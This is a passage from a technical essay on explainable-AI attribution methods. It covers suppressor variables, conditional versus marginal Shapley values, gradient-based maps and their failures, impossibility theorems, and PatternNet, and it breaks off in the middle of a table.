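Without $x_2$, the model can no longer cancel the shared noise in $x_1$. Shuffling $x_2$ raises the error about twice as much as deleting it, because the shuffled values also add noise. With $c = 0.8$ and noise variances of 0.8 and 0.5, values that Wilming and colleagues use in one of their figures, deletion raises the error by 0.25 for the suppressor and 1.02 for the informative feature, while shuffling raises it by 0.51 and 1.91. The suppressor's weight is −0.71 and the informative feature's is 0.70, so ranking the features by absolute weight would put the suppressor first. Wilming and colleagues therefore treat faithfulness tests as attribution methods in their own right.

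Some methods that account for how the features vary together give the suppressor exactly zero. A partial dependence plot ignores how they vary together. It combines each value of $x_2$ with every value of $x_1$ in the data and averages the model's output, which gives a straight line with slope $w_2$. A marginal plot averages the output only over examples that have the given value of $x_2$. In the data, a high $x_2$ tends to come with a high $x_1$ (if $c$ is positive), and the model subtracts one from the other, so the average is zero everywhere. The pattern gives the suppressor zero for the same reason, and so does pattern-based attribution, which multiplies by the pattern. The feature importance ranking measure (FIRM) is also zero because it is the standard deviation of the marginal plot's curve.

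Wilming and colleagues credit these successes to the use of data statistics, including correlations. But that can't be the whole explanation, because one version of SHAP uses the same statistics and still credits the suppressor. This version, the conditional one, replaces absent features with values that are typical given the features present. Rearranged, the formula that Wilming and colleagues derive for the suppressor's score is

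$$\phi_2 = \tfrac12\big(f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid x_1]\big).$$

The suppressor $x_2$ doesn't help predict the output on its own, so it contributes nothing when it is added first. But it helps a good deal once $x_1$ is known, and the Shapley value averages its contribution over both orders, so the result is not zero. The methods that give zero relate each feature to the output separately and don't measure what it adds to the others.

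The effect can be large. Suppose that in the toy model $y$ and the noise are Gaussian with variances 1 and 4. The expected output given the sample's reading alone is one fifth of that reading. For the input $(2.5, 2)$ this is 0.5, which happens to equal the actual output, and the conditional scores are $(0.5, 0)$. For $(-2.5, -3)$ the expected output is −0.5, and the scores are $(0, 0.5)$. The paint and the prediction are the same in both cases, but the sample gets all the credit in the first and the wall gets all of it in the second.

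The two-feature problem is a clean test because the suppressor is completely unrelated to the target. In real data, a suppressor might contain a trace of the signal, and Wilming and colleagues concede that nobody can then say exactly what score it should get.

### A benchmark with 64 pixels

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* measures how much this matters on images of 8 by 8 pixels. Each image mixes a signal, a distractor and correlated random noise in nearly the same layout as the 64-channel simulation described earlier. The signal forms two blobs on the left. The distractor also has two blobs, one overlapping the signal's upper blob and the other at the top right. Nothing in the right half is related to the class, so any importance there is a false positive. The signal makes up 0 to 8% of the mixture, and the distractor and noise share the rest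 equally.

For each signal strength, the experimenters generated 100 datasets, each with 800 training images and 200 validation images. They fitted logistic regression without a penalty, once with a standard program and once as a single-layer neural network, because some attribution methods work only on networks. Validation accuracy rose from 50% with no signal to nearly perfect with 8% signal.

They scored the heat maps with two measures. The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen signal pixel scores higher than a randomly chosen pixel without signal, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The second measure is the proportion of signal pixels among those scoring above a threshold, which is set so that at least 90% of the pixels without signal fall below it. A model need not use every signal pixel, so this measure penalises a map only slightly for missing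 some, but it does penalise high scores on pixels without signal.

The pattern, FIRM, and Kindermans and colleagues' PatternNet and PatternAttribution scored almost perfectly at 8% signal. (For a linear model, PatternNet returns the pattern and PatternAttribution is the pattern-based attribution from the table above.) SHAP, LRP and deep Taylor decomposition did moderately well. LIME and two permutation methods levelled off at an AUROC of around 0.6, not much better than guessing. LRP and the permutation methods assigned much more importance to the top-right blob, which has no signal, than to the bottom-left blob, which has signal and no distractor. SHAP ran with an option that accounts for correlations between features but still produced false positives, as the two-feature formula would suggest.

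In a harder version, the signal occupied only the top-left blob, where the distractor covered it completely. The classifier then depended more heavily on the top-right blob to cancel the distractor. Accuracy fell slightly, but map precision fell considerably for the methods that suppressors mislead.

The high scores of the pattern methods are less impressive than they look, because the experimenters defined the correct answer as the pixels where the signal pattern is non-zero. For an unpenalised linear model with enough data, the covariance formula estimates exactly that pattern. The result shows that 800 images are enough for a good estimate, but it can't show that an explanation should contain the signal pattern. As *Scrutinizing XAI* acknowledges, the covariances between the pixels and the class label would do just as well, so a method can get a perfect score without revealing anything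 about the classifier it is meant to explain.

PatternNet and PatternAttribution also scored best on individual images, but their maps point to the same weakness. Each map closely matched the method's average map and barely resembled the image itself. This is reasonable when the signal is always in the same place, but a doctor would learn little from such a map about why a model flagged a particular patient.

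The evidence against the other methods is stronger. Their false positives don't come from a complicated network or a badly trained model. Users who concluded that the right half of the image is related to the class would be wrong. *Scrutinizing XAI* makes no claim about how often this happens in practice and recommends simulations with realistic data for each application.

### Whether a suppressor deserves importance

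All these comparisons count importance on a suppressor as a mistake. Haufe and colleagues defend this view in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, where they argue that attribution methods need the statistical association property, which Wilming and other researchers had introduced in earlier papers:

$$e_j \text{ indicates importance} \;\Rightarrow\; x_j \text{ is statistically related to } y,$$

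where $e_j$ is the score of feature $j$. Their argument begins with what people do with heat maps. A radiologist is more likely to trust a cancer diagnosis if the map highlights tissue that she also considers cancerous. A geneticist takes a highlighted gene as a lead for the next experiment, and a doctor in intensive care may see a highlighted variable as something to treat. They all assume that the highlighted feature has something to do with the target. If the method doesn't guarantee this, they can't safely draw their conclusions, however accurately the map describes the model.

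Errors may also reinforce themselves. Wilming and colleagues imagine a pathologist who searches a heat map for familiar structures and ignores the unfamiliar ones. Since a suppressor reliably helps the model, it will keep appearing on the maps, and experts may come to believe it is a sign of disease.

The requirement only rules out highlighting features unrelated to the target. A method that gave every feature a score of zero would satisfy it, as would one that highlighted a feature related to the target but ignored by the model. Haufe and colleagues therefore call the property necessary but not sufficient. *Scrutinizing XAI* suggests combining a map of the features related to the target with a map of the features the model uses, and keeping only what appears in both. Pattern-based attribution does something similar for linear models, because its score is zero if either the weight or the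 pattern is zero.

In other ways the requirement may be too strong. Haufe and colleagues note that various researchers want to use attribution methods to discover, for instance, genes that contribute to a disease through a complex interaction. But in an interaction, each gene may be unrelated to the disease by itself, with only the combination making a difference. The requirement would then rule out giving importance to the genes the researchers are looking for. This can't happen in a linear model with an additive signal, but it becomes a problem when models are non-linear.

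Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, make the case for the opposite standard. They treat an algorithm as a system whose inputs cause its output, and they separate the real property of an object from the number that someone feeds into the computer. The brightness of the wall is a fact about the room, and the wall reading is an entry in a vector. They ask how the output would respond if someone set certain entries by hand and left the others to vary as they usually do. Setting one entry in a computer doesn't alter the others, so the usual correlation between the entries set by hand and the rest no longer applies:

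$$\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid do(X_S = x_S)] = \mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})].$$

Here $S$ is the set of entries that have been set, $\bar S$ contains the rest, and "do" marks an intervention, not an observation. It is enough that the inputs cause the output, so we don't need to know how the features influence each other in the real world. The right-hand side is the marginal version of SHAP, which draws the absent features from the data independently of the present ones.

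Janzing and colleagues support this with an example in which $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$ and the two features are always equal, both 0 or both 1 with equal probability. The model ignores $x_2$. When both features are 1, the output is ½ above its average. Conditional Shapley values give ¼ to each feature, because seeing $x_2$ reveals $x_1$. Marginal Shapley values give ½ to $x_1$ and nothing to $x_2$. Janzing and colleagues regard any credit for $x_2$ as wrong. By the same standard, the wall in the paint example should get a non-zero score. The developers of SHAP had originally proposed the conditional version and used the marginal one as an approximation that was easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues argue that the marginal version is itself the right definition.

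Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, think that neither the marginal nor the conditional version is better in general and that the choice should depend on the application. For a linear model with coefficients $\beta_i$ and feature averages $\mu_i$, the marginal scores are $\beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$. Conditional scores instead spread credit among correlated features. In a model fitted to health-survey data on 25,535 people to predict death within five years, body mass index received conditional credit although the model had no access to it. It received credit because it correlated with features the model did use, such as waist circumference. Chen and colleagues suggest that auditors could use conditional scores to show that a model depends indirectly on a sensitive attribute its developers had removed.

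In one experiment, they trained a logistic regression on data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site, to predict whether borrowers would default. They then "improved" each applicant by setting up to ten features to the average, in order of their Shapley values. The marginal ranking lowered the predicted risk much faster. This is almost true by definition, since setting feature $i$ to its average changes the score of a linear model by exactly $\beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$. The experiment confirms that marginal scores describe the model, but it does not show whether an applicant who made these changes would be any more likely to repay the loan. Haufe and colleagues warn against assuming so.

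In another experiment, Chen and colleagues used gene activity data from patients with leukaemia. They picked 40 of 1,000 genes at random and simulated a drug response as the sum of those genes' activities plus noise. They then fitted a Lasso, a linear model with a penalty that pushes many weights to zero, and ranked the genes by their average Shapley values. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes than the marginal one. A Lasso tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others, and conditional values give some credit to the dropped genes. The marginal ranking also improved when Chen and colleagues changed the penalty to one that spreads weight over correlated features. That model took seconds to fit, whereas the preparatory calculation for the conditional values took six hours.

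Being "true to the data" in this sense is different from having the statistical association property. As the two-feature formula showed, conditional Shapley values can give all the credit for a prediction to a suppressor. The gene experiment couldn't reveal this because the model had exact measurements of the 40 genes that determine the response, so they contained no distractor to cancel. The experiment also defines the right answer differently from the 64-pixel benchmark. It counts a gene as correct if it has a non-zero weight in the rule that generated the response, whereas a pattern would probably also highlight many genes that are only correlated with those. Different methods would therefore score well in the two experiments even if both were perfectly designed.

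A third option is to account for what causes the features. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) still intervenes on a feature, but the intervention also changes the features that causally depend on it. When a common cause produces both features, as the lamp does in the paint example, the result is the same as for marginal Shapley values, and the wall keeps its full score of −2 for the input $(2.5, 2)$. If the brightness of the wall directly affected the sample's reading, for instance through reflected light, the scores would work out to $(1.5, -1)$, so the suppressor would still get half its earlier score.

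Much of the disagreement arises because people have different changes in mind. Turning up the lamp changes both readings but not the output, and cases like this make Haufe and colleagues doubt whether a model "uses" a suppressor. Janzing and colleagues would change only the number that enters the algorithm, which does change the output. Both calculations are correct, but the first predicts what happens when the lighting varies and the second what happens when a sensor breaks.

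Changing one entry at a time can produce inputs that never occur, such as a sample photographed under a bright lamp next to a wall in a dark room. This does no harm for a linear model, because the formula is the same everywhere, but a non-linear model may behave unpredictably on such inputs. Changing entries together, according to their correlations in the data, avoids this problem but gives credit to features that the model does not use.

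### Debugging, discovery and the choice of sensors

Someone with a specific purpose often has good reason to prefer one attribution method over another, though Sarpong and Commey consider it usually pointless to ask which of two methods is correct, since the answer depends on which axioms one prefers.

Debugging usually calls for the answer that is true to the model. If someone hangs a poster behind the paint samples and the predictions go wrong, the developer needs a map that highlights the wall. A pattern would leave the wall blank, and the developer would look elsewhere. *Scrutinizing XAI* accepts that influence on the output can be useful for debugging but maintains that it isn't enough without the data distribution. That is a fair point when the developer has to decide what to do next, because a highlighted watermark may be a shortcut to remove, while a highlighted wall may be a correction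 the model needs. Checking whether the feature is related to the target in the training data helps to tell these cases apart and requires only the data and the labels.

In scientific discovery, a researcher who wants to know which brain regions or genes vary with a disease has no use for a region that only helps the model cancel out the heartbeat, and false leads waste time and money. The statistical association property is a sensible minimum requirement for this purpose, and the pattern of a good linear model satisfies it approximately. Association isn't enough to show which of several correlated genes drives the response. For that, the researcher needs experiments or strong assumptions about causes.

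Haufe and colleagues argue that every purpose they discuss requires the association property, but one of their own examples contradicts this. In it, a developer wants to find all the features a model uses in order to remove the rest. A method with the association property would give suppressors zero importance, which would lead the developer to delete features the model depends on.

Even a map that is true to the model can mislead an engineer who has to decide which sensor to keep. In the toy model with a signal variance of 1 and a noise variance of 4, deleting the wall sensor and leaving the other weight at 1 raises the mean squared error from 0 to 4, which is worse than always guessing the average. Refitting the model to the remaining sensor gives an error of only 0.8, so deleting the sensor without refitting exaggerates the loss by a factor of five. Deletion tests also mislead when a model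 puts all its weight on one of two identical thermometers, because that one looks indispensable even though the engineer could remove either. The reliable way to value a sensor is to refit the model without it and compare the errors on new data.

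## What changes when the model is non-linear

For a linear model, several attribution methods become interchangeable once they share a baseline $b$. The gradient multiplied by $x_i - b_i$, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values all give feature $i$ the score

$$w_i(x_i - b_i).$$

In a linear model, the gradient is the same everywhere, so averaging it along a path makes no difference. Adding feature $i$ changes the output by the same amount whichever other features are present, so the order in which features are added doesn't matter either.

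In a linear model, we can use this number to answer three questions. Suppose a feature has weight 3 and is 2 above its baseline, so its score is 6. Resetting the feature to its baseline would lower the output by 6. The feature also accounts for 6 of the total difference between $f(x)$ and $f(b)$. Dividing the score by 2 gives back the weight, which is the rate at which the output changes when the feature moves slightly, at this input or any other. Someone who confuses these questions still gets the right answers. (Whether the feature is related to the target is a separate question, as suppressors show.) In a non-linear model, a score can be correct for one of the three questions and badly wrong for another.

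Some attribution methods still agree in simple non-linear networks. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) proves that backpropagation with a modified derivative at each neuron computes both a common version of LRP and a related method, DeepLIFT. In ReLU networks without biases, and with a baseline of zeros, both methods equal gradient times input, as *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out. Integrated Gradients gives the same scores, because doubling the input of such a network doubles its output, so the gradient stays constant on the line from zero to the input. Similar maps from these methods therefore don't confirm each other for such a network, since the methods all compute the same thing. Shapley values can differ from these scores even here, as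 they did for $\min(x_1, x_2)$, which a ReLU network without biases can compute.

### A product of two signals

*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* contains a small model with both a suppressor and a real non-linearity:

$$x = (s_1 + d,\; s_2 - d,\; d), \qquad f(x) = (x_1 - x_3)(x_2 + x_3) = s_1s_2.$$

The signals $s_1$ and $s_2$ and the distractor $d$ are independent Gaussian variables with mean zero. Two sensors pick up a signal each, along with the same interference but with opposite signs, and a third sensor records only the interference. The class is the sign of the output, so it depends on whether the two signals have the same sign. The gradient is

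$$\nabla f(x) = (x_2 + x_3,\;\; x_1 - x_3,\;\; x_1 - x_2 - 2x_3) = (s_2,\; s_1,\; s_1 - s_2),$$

which is non-zero for the suppressor $x_3$ unless the two signals happen to be equal.

Let $s_1 = 1$, $s_2 = 2$ and $d = 1$, so the input is $(2, 1, 1)$ and the output is 2. The baseline is zero. The scores below and all later figures for this model are plain arithmetic, not results from the paper.

| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | Sum |
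|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2 | 1 | −1 | |
| Gradient times input | 4 | 1 | −1 | 4 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 2 |
| Shapley values | 2 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 2 |
| Drop in output when the input is set to zero | 4 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Pattern over the whole data set | 0 | 0 | 0 | |

Gradient times input scores add up to twice the output, because doubling all the inputs quadruples the output. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along the path from the zero input. The gradient grows linearly from zero along this path, so its average is half its final value, and the scores are half those of gradient times input. Shapley values equal the Integrated Gradients scores because the model only combines inputs in pairs, and both methods divide each pair's effect equally. All four methods in the upper rows give the suppressor as much weight, in absolute value, as $x_2$, which contains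 a signal.

The three questions also have different answers for the suppressor, $x_3$. With the other two inputs fixed, the output is $(2 - x_3)(1 + x_3)$. This is 2 when $x_3$ is 1, rises to 2.25 as $x_3$ falls to one half, and returns to 2 when $x_3$ reaches zero. A small increase in $x_3$ from 1 therefore lowers the output at a rate of 1, while removing $x_3$ leaves the output unchanged. Its share of the output is −0.5. Each number is correct for its own question, but in a linear model any one of them would determine the other two.

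As in the linear case, the scores depend on noise that the model cancels. If $d$ is −3 and the signals stay the same, the input is $(-2, 5, -3)$. The output is still 2 and the gradient is unchanged, but the Integrated Gradients and Shapley scores change to $(-2, 2.5, 1.5)$.

The covariance correction removes the suppressor from the explanation, but it removes everything else too. For the first input,

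$$\mathrm{Cov}(x_1, f) = \mathbb{E}[(s_1 + d)\,s_1s_2] = \mathbb{E}[s_1^2]\,\mathbb{E}[s_2] + \mathbb{E}[d]\,\mathbb{E}[s_1]\,\mathbb{E}[s_2] = 0,$$

and the other two covariances vanish in the same way. When $s_2$ is positive, $x_1$ rises with the output, and when $s_2$ is negative it falls. Over the whole data set the two trends cancel. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* therefore computes the covariance only from data near the input it explains.

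A more sensitive measure of dependence wouldn't fix the global pattern, because each input by itself is independent of the class, as in the earlier case of interacting genes. By the statistical association property, none of the three would count as important. Together, $x_1$ and $x_2$ give some information about the class, while $x_3$ paired with either one gives none. But all three together determine the class exactly, so even a test on pairs would miss what $x_3$ contributes to the model. A definition of false positives for non-linear problems therefore has to specify which combinations of inputs count.

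### Flat regions and sudden jumps

The product model's gradient changes smoothly and slowly, but real networks often have outputs that level off in some places and gradients that jump in others.

A function saturates when its output barely changes with its inputs, as often happens when a classifier makes a confident prediction. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* turns the product into a classifier with output $\tanh(f(x)/\tau)$, which runs from −1 to 1 and switches more sharply between them for smaller $\tau$. With $\tau = 0.5$, the output at $(2, 1, 1)$ is 0.999 and the gradient is roughly $(0.005, 0.003, -0.003)$. The chain rule multiplies the product's gradient by 0.0027 at this input and by about 2 where the output is near 0, a factor about 750 times as large. A gradient map is therefore faintest for the most confident predictions.

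Integrated Gradients avoids this, as it did for the one-input network with a flat stretch. Its scores are $(1.00, 0.25, -0.25)$, which add up to the output. But they have the same proportions as before, so correcting for saturation does not solve the suppressor problem.

Methods that remove one feature at a time can also fail when the model saturates. For $f = \min(x_1 + x_2, 1)$ at the input $(1, 1)$, both gradients are zero, and setting either input to zero leaves the output at 1. Setting both to zero lowers it to 0. A dog detector might behave similarly on a photograph of two dogs if either dog is enough for a detection. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values give each input one half, which is a good reason to use them when features can replace each other.

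A ReLU network is linear within small regions of the input space, so its gradient is constant inside each region and changes abruptly at the border. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) studied these changes in randomly weighted networks with one input, one output and 200 neurons per hidden layer. They computed the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the gradient drifted like a random walk, so neighbouring inputs had similar gradients. With 24 layers, it looked like white noise, and the gradient at one input was almost no help in predicting the gradient at the next.

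They also proved that the similarity falls exponentially with depth. The gradient is a sum over all paths through the network on which every neuron is active. For a typical input, half the neurons in each layer are active, and for a typical pair of inputs, a quarter are active for both. So each additional layer halves the fraction of one input's active paths that the other input shares. With $L$ layers between a neuron and the output, the correlation between the gradients for two typical inputs is

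$$\frac{1}{2^L},$$

or about 0.001 for ten layers. Residual networks, in which each layer adds its result to its input instead of replacing it, hold up much better. With the usual normalisation of each layer, the correlation falls only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{L}$. For a residual network with 100 layers, Balduzzi and colleagues predict a correlation of 0.1, or 0.7 if the designer scales down each layer's contribution to a tenth.

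Balduzzi and colleagues wanted to explain why very deep networks are hard to train. Their theorems apply to networks before training, and they expect training to reduce the shattering. Their work gives a reason to suspect that two nearly identical photographs could get different gradient maps, but it doesn't estimate how often this happens with a trained classifier. SmoothGrad reduces the jumps in the gradient by averaging it over many noisy copies of the input, but the result then describes the neighbourhood around the input rather than the input itself.

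### Different maps for identical predictions

A classifier with several classes computes a raw score $f_i(x)$ for each class $i$, called a logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities:

$$p_i(x) = \frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}.$$

Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, observe that this number can depend on the input. Replacing every $f_i(x)$ with $f_i(x) + g(x)$, for any function $g$, preserves all predictions and the training loss, but it adds $\nabla g(x)$ to the gradient of every logit.

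For example, suppose one class has the product model $f$ as its logit and the other has the logit 0. At $(2, 1, 1)$ the gradient for the first class is $(2, 1, -1)$. Adding $x_3$ to both logits changes it to $(2, 1, 0)$, and the suppressor disappears from the map. Adding $100x_2$ instead changes it to $(2, 101, -1)$. All three classifiers give the same probabilities for every input. Explaining the difference between two logits avoids this problem, and so does using the gradient of the loss. However, Srinivas and Fleuret also show that two models with similar losses can have very different loss gradients.

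If logit gradients can be almost anything, it is odd that those of ordinary image classifiers have so much recognisable structure. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that the logits contain an implicit model of the data. One can treat $e^{f_i(x)}$ as proportional to the probability of finding image $x$ together with class $i$. If all classes are equally common, it follows that

$$\nabla f_i(x) = \nabla \log p(x \mid \text{class } i).$$

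On this view, the gradient shows which changes would make the picture more typical of its class. A bluer sky might make a picture of a bird more typical, even if the sky doesn't help distinguish birds from aeroplanes.

They tested the idea on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, by training a network with an extra objective that brings the implicit model closer to the real distribution of images. Accuracy fell from 78.0% to 72.2%, but the gradients became more structured and worked better as explanations. Making the implicit model worse had the opposite effect. A map may therefore look clear and convincing partly because of what the network has learned about how a class looks, and less because of how it tells classes apart.

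This also affects faithfulness tests that delete pixels and record the drop in the logit. According to Srinivas and Fleuret, the drop measures how much less typical the altered image is under the implicit model. They recommend measuring the change in probability or accuracy as well.

### Highlighting the empty half of an image

*Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) introduced a data set called BlockMNIST to check gradient maps against a known answer. Each image has two square blocks, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The other contains a figure made of straight lines, which is the same in every image. The digit is at the top in half of the images and at the bottom in the rest.

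A simple fully connected network and a residual network both classified 99.99% of the test images correctly. Blanking out the line figure changed almost none of the predictions. Yet the gradient maps highlighted the line figure as well as the digit.

Shah and colleagues suspected that the maps were highlighting places where other images have their digits, an effect they call feature leakage. To test this, they made a version of the data set in which the digit is always at the top. On that version, the gradient maps highlighted only the digit. Integrated Gradients, LRP, Guided Backpropagation, SmoothGrad and occlusion (which covers one patch of the image at a time) showed the same leakage on the original data set. For some images, LRP on the residual network highlighted only the line figure.

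They also proved that leakage can occur in a simplified setting. Each input has $d$ blocks, with the signal in one of the first $d/2$ and only noise in the last $d/2$. For an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer, one of the solutions that separate the classes by the largest possible margin has a gradient of equal size in all of the first $d/2$ blocks and zero in the rest. In an experiment with ten blocks, a trained network with 10,000 hidden neurons also gave equal weight to all five blocks that could contain the signal.

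The gradient may still be right about the model. If someone drew part of a digit over the line figure, the output might well change, and the gradient measures the effect of small changes of that kind. Shah and colleagues accept that this is natural in hindsight, but point out that a reader will probably take the map to mean that the line figure contributed to the prediction. In the product model, the gradient for $x_3$ also differs from the effect of removing $x_3$. Leakage in the occlusion maps is harder to explain this way, since covering the whole block hardly ever changed the predicted class. Perhaps covering it changed the score but not the class.

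The model has no noise to cancel, so the line figure isn't a suppressor. A global pattern wouldn't remove it from the explanation. Averaged over all images, the difference between zeros and ones appears in both halves at half strength, so the pattern would highlight both halves of every image.

Adversarial training, which trains a network on images altered slightly to mislead it, largely removed the leakage. Networks trained this way were equally accurate, and their gradients highlighted only the digit. Leakage therefore depends on the particular trained network, and can differ between two models with the same accuracy on the same task.

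Nobody knows which pixels a correct explanation should highlight in an ordinary photograph, so Shah and colleagues tested gradients by training new networks. They trained one on only the pixels with the largest gradients and another on only the pixels with the smallest. For residual networks on two collections of photographs, the pixels with the smallest gradients gave better accuracy whenever they kept less than 40% of the image. For a simple network on pictures of house numbers, the pixels with the largest gradients did better, as one would hope. Because a new network does the classifying, the test mainly measures whether the highlighted pixels are related to the target, so a faithful map of a model that relied on uninformative pixels would also fail it.

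### The same score for opposite behaviour

Many people prefer Integrated Gradients and SHAP to the plain gradient because both satisfy attractive axioms. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that two of these axioms, completeness and linearity, can make the scores useless for predicting how a model behaves near an input. Completeness here also allows the baseline to be a distribution, in which case the scores add up to $f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)]$ with $X$ drawn from it. A method is linear if, for any model of the form $f(x) = \sum_j f_j(x_j)$, it gives each feature the score that feature would get for its own function $f_j$ alone. This is a property of the method, and the functions $f_j$ may be curved. The marginal version of SHAP satisfies both axioms, as does Integrated Gradients under mild smoothness conditions. Bilodeau and colleagues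 expect a similar result for conditional SHAP but leave the proof to future work.

Suppose a loan applicant wants to know whether a higher income would raise or lower the model's estimate of the chance of repayment. The applicant sees only the scores and has to decide whether the output rises or falls as feature $j$ moves within a distance $\delta$ of its current value. Let the specificity be the probability of a correct answer for the hardest rising model, and the sensitivity the same probability for the hardest falling model. For any complete and linear method, and any way of interpreting its scores,

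$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1.$$

Tossing a coin also gives a sum of 1. The same bound holds for any other pair of local behaviours, including "the output changes" and "the output stays the same". An auditor needs to distinguish these two when checking whether a watermark on an X-ray affects a diagnosis.

The theorem has two conditions. Part of the baseline distribution must lie outside the interval of width $2\delta$ around the current value, as it does when the baseline is a black image or a varied training set. The set of possible models must also include functions that behave in either way inside the interval and are piecewise linear outside it. Moderately sized ReLU networks meet the second condition.

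Two models with a single input are enough to see why it holds:

$$A(t) = t, \qquad B(t) = \min(2t,\; 4 - t).$$

$A$ and $B$ both equal 0 at the baseline $t = 0$ and 2 at the input $t = 2$, so completeness requires a score of 2 for each. Yet $A$ is increasing at $t = 2$, while $B$ is decreasing. The general proof likewise takes any two behaviours near the input and adjusts the functions farther from it until the scores match.

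A score of zero can also mislead. Bilodeau and colleagues cite researchers who studied cancer trials and concluded from Shapley values near zero that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on survival. In the product model, the input $(3, -1, 2)$ has $s_1 = s_2 = 1$ and an output of 1. The Shapley values are $(1.5, -0.5, 0)$, so $x_3$ scores zero, but setting $x_3$ to zero changes the output to −3 and reverses the predicted class.

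The theorem doesn't apply to linear models because their slope is constant. The slope between the baseline and the input is also the slope at the input, so dividing the score by $x_i - b_i$ recovers it. This can fail for models that are only slightly more complicated. Bilodeau and colleagues consider functions of the form $ax^n - x$ at $x = 1$, with $a$ drawn from a standard Gaussian. For a certain range of baselines, the score has the wrong sign for between a quarter and a half of these functions. For example, $x^2 - x$ has a slope of 1 at that point, but its score is −0.75 if the baseline has mean 0 and variance 0.75.

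Specificity and sensitivity refer to the worst possible models, and trained networks might behave much better. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this by training ten networks on each of five tabular data sets and three image collections. They moved single features by up to 10% of their range and checked whether the scores predicted the direction and size of the response. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular data, but no method did much better than chance on images. The image result may matter less, because the features were single pixels and people usually read heat maps by region. The tabular result is more worrying, since applicants and doctors ask about single features such as income or blood pressure.

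The theorem leaves several options open. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient can always distinguish a sensitive model from an insensitive one if the changes are small enough. For larger changes, they recommend evaluating the model at many points near the input. Suppose the output changes by at most $L$ per unit of the feature, and the user wants to detect a change of $\varepsilon$ within a distance $\delta$. With $n$ random evaluations, a simple test never raises a false alarm and detects the change with probability of at least

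$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n.$$

For $L = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, five evaluations give 92%. The number of evaluations needed rises exponentially with the number of features that vary together, and a ten-pixel watermark takes about 20,000. So direct testing works well for a precise question about a few features, but it can't produce a general-purpose map of an image.

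Integrated Gradients and SHAP satisfy both axioms in the theorem, but users can't draw the conclusions they want from the scores. Later work sometimes overstates this result. For example, Sarpong and Commey summarise it as proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) does prove a conflict, but between different requirements. Equally accurate models may rely on different features. For example, given two identical thermometers, one model may use the first and another the second. A ranking that is faithful to each model then has to change with the model, so it can't be stable. The only way to avoid this conflict is to leave the thermometers tied, which makes the ranking incomplete. The proof takes four lines, and the proof checker Lean has verified it along with about 300 related theorems.

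This conflict already exists for linear models. For two correlated features, *The Attribution Impossibility* gives an infinite ratio of importance under the Lasso, which may drop one of them. For boosted decision trees, the ratio is $1/(1-\rho^2)$, where $\rho$ is the correlation, or about 5 when the correlation is 0.9. Experiments showed that the formula for trees needed adjusting even though Lean had verified it, because Lean checks only that a result follows from its assumptions. Averaging the scores over many trained models makes a ranking more stable, but the average may not describe the model that a hospital or bank uses.

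## Correcting each neuron: PatternNet and PatternAttribution

A single pattern for a whole model can be blank, as it was for the product model. But each neuron in a network is a linear model up to its ReLU, so Kindermans and colleagues correct one neuron at a time and pass the result back through the layers. They consider networks made of weighted sums, ReLUs and max-pooling, which keeps the largest of several neighbouring values.

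### Splitting a neuron's input

Let $x$ now be the list of values that a neuron receives from the layer below, $w$ its weights, and $y = w^\top x$ its sum before the ReLU. Kindermans and colleagues split the input into a signal and a distractor, $x = s + d$, with

$$w^\top s = y, \qquad w^\top d = 0.$$

A neuron in the middle of a network has no known correct output, so there is no target in the earlier sense. The neuron's own output serves as the target instead, and the signal is the part of the input that varies with it. Kindermans and colleagues assume that training has made $w$ good at extracting $y$. If it hasn't, the pattern will include leftover noise, as it did in the ridge example.

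These two conditions don't determine the split. For almost any direction $u$, the estimate $\hat s = u\,y/(w^\top u)$ satisfies both. Kindermans and colleagues therefore look at what a signal estimator $S$ discards, $\hat d = x - S(x)$. If the discarded part really contains only the distractor, it should be useless for predicting $y$. They search for the weighted sum $v^\top \hat d$ that correlates most strongly with the neuron's output, and define the quality of the estimator as

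$$\rho(S) = 1 - \max_v\, \mathrm{corr}\big(w^\top x,\; v^\top (x - S(x))\big).$$

A value of 1 means no linear formula can recover anything about $y$ from the discarded part, while a value near 0 means one can recover almost all of it. An ordinary least-squares regression from $\hat d$ to $y$ gives the best $v$.

The table shows three estimators applied to the toy problem $x = (y + \varepsilon, \varepsilon)$ with weights $(1,-1)$. The values of $\rho$ are calculated from a signal variance of 1 and a noise variance of 4.

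| Estimator | Formula | Estimated signal | Discarded part | $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | $x$ | $(y+\varepsilon,\ \varepsilon)$ | $(0,\ 0)$ | undefined |
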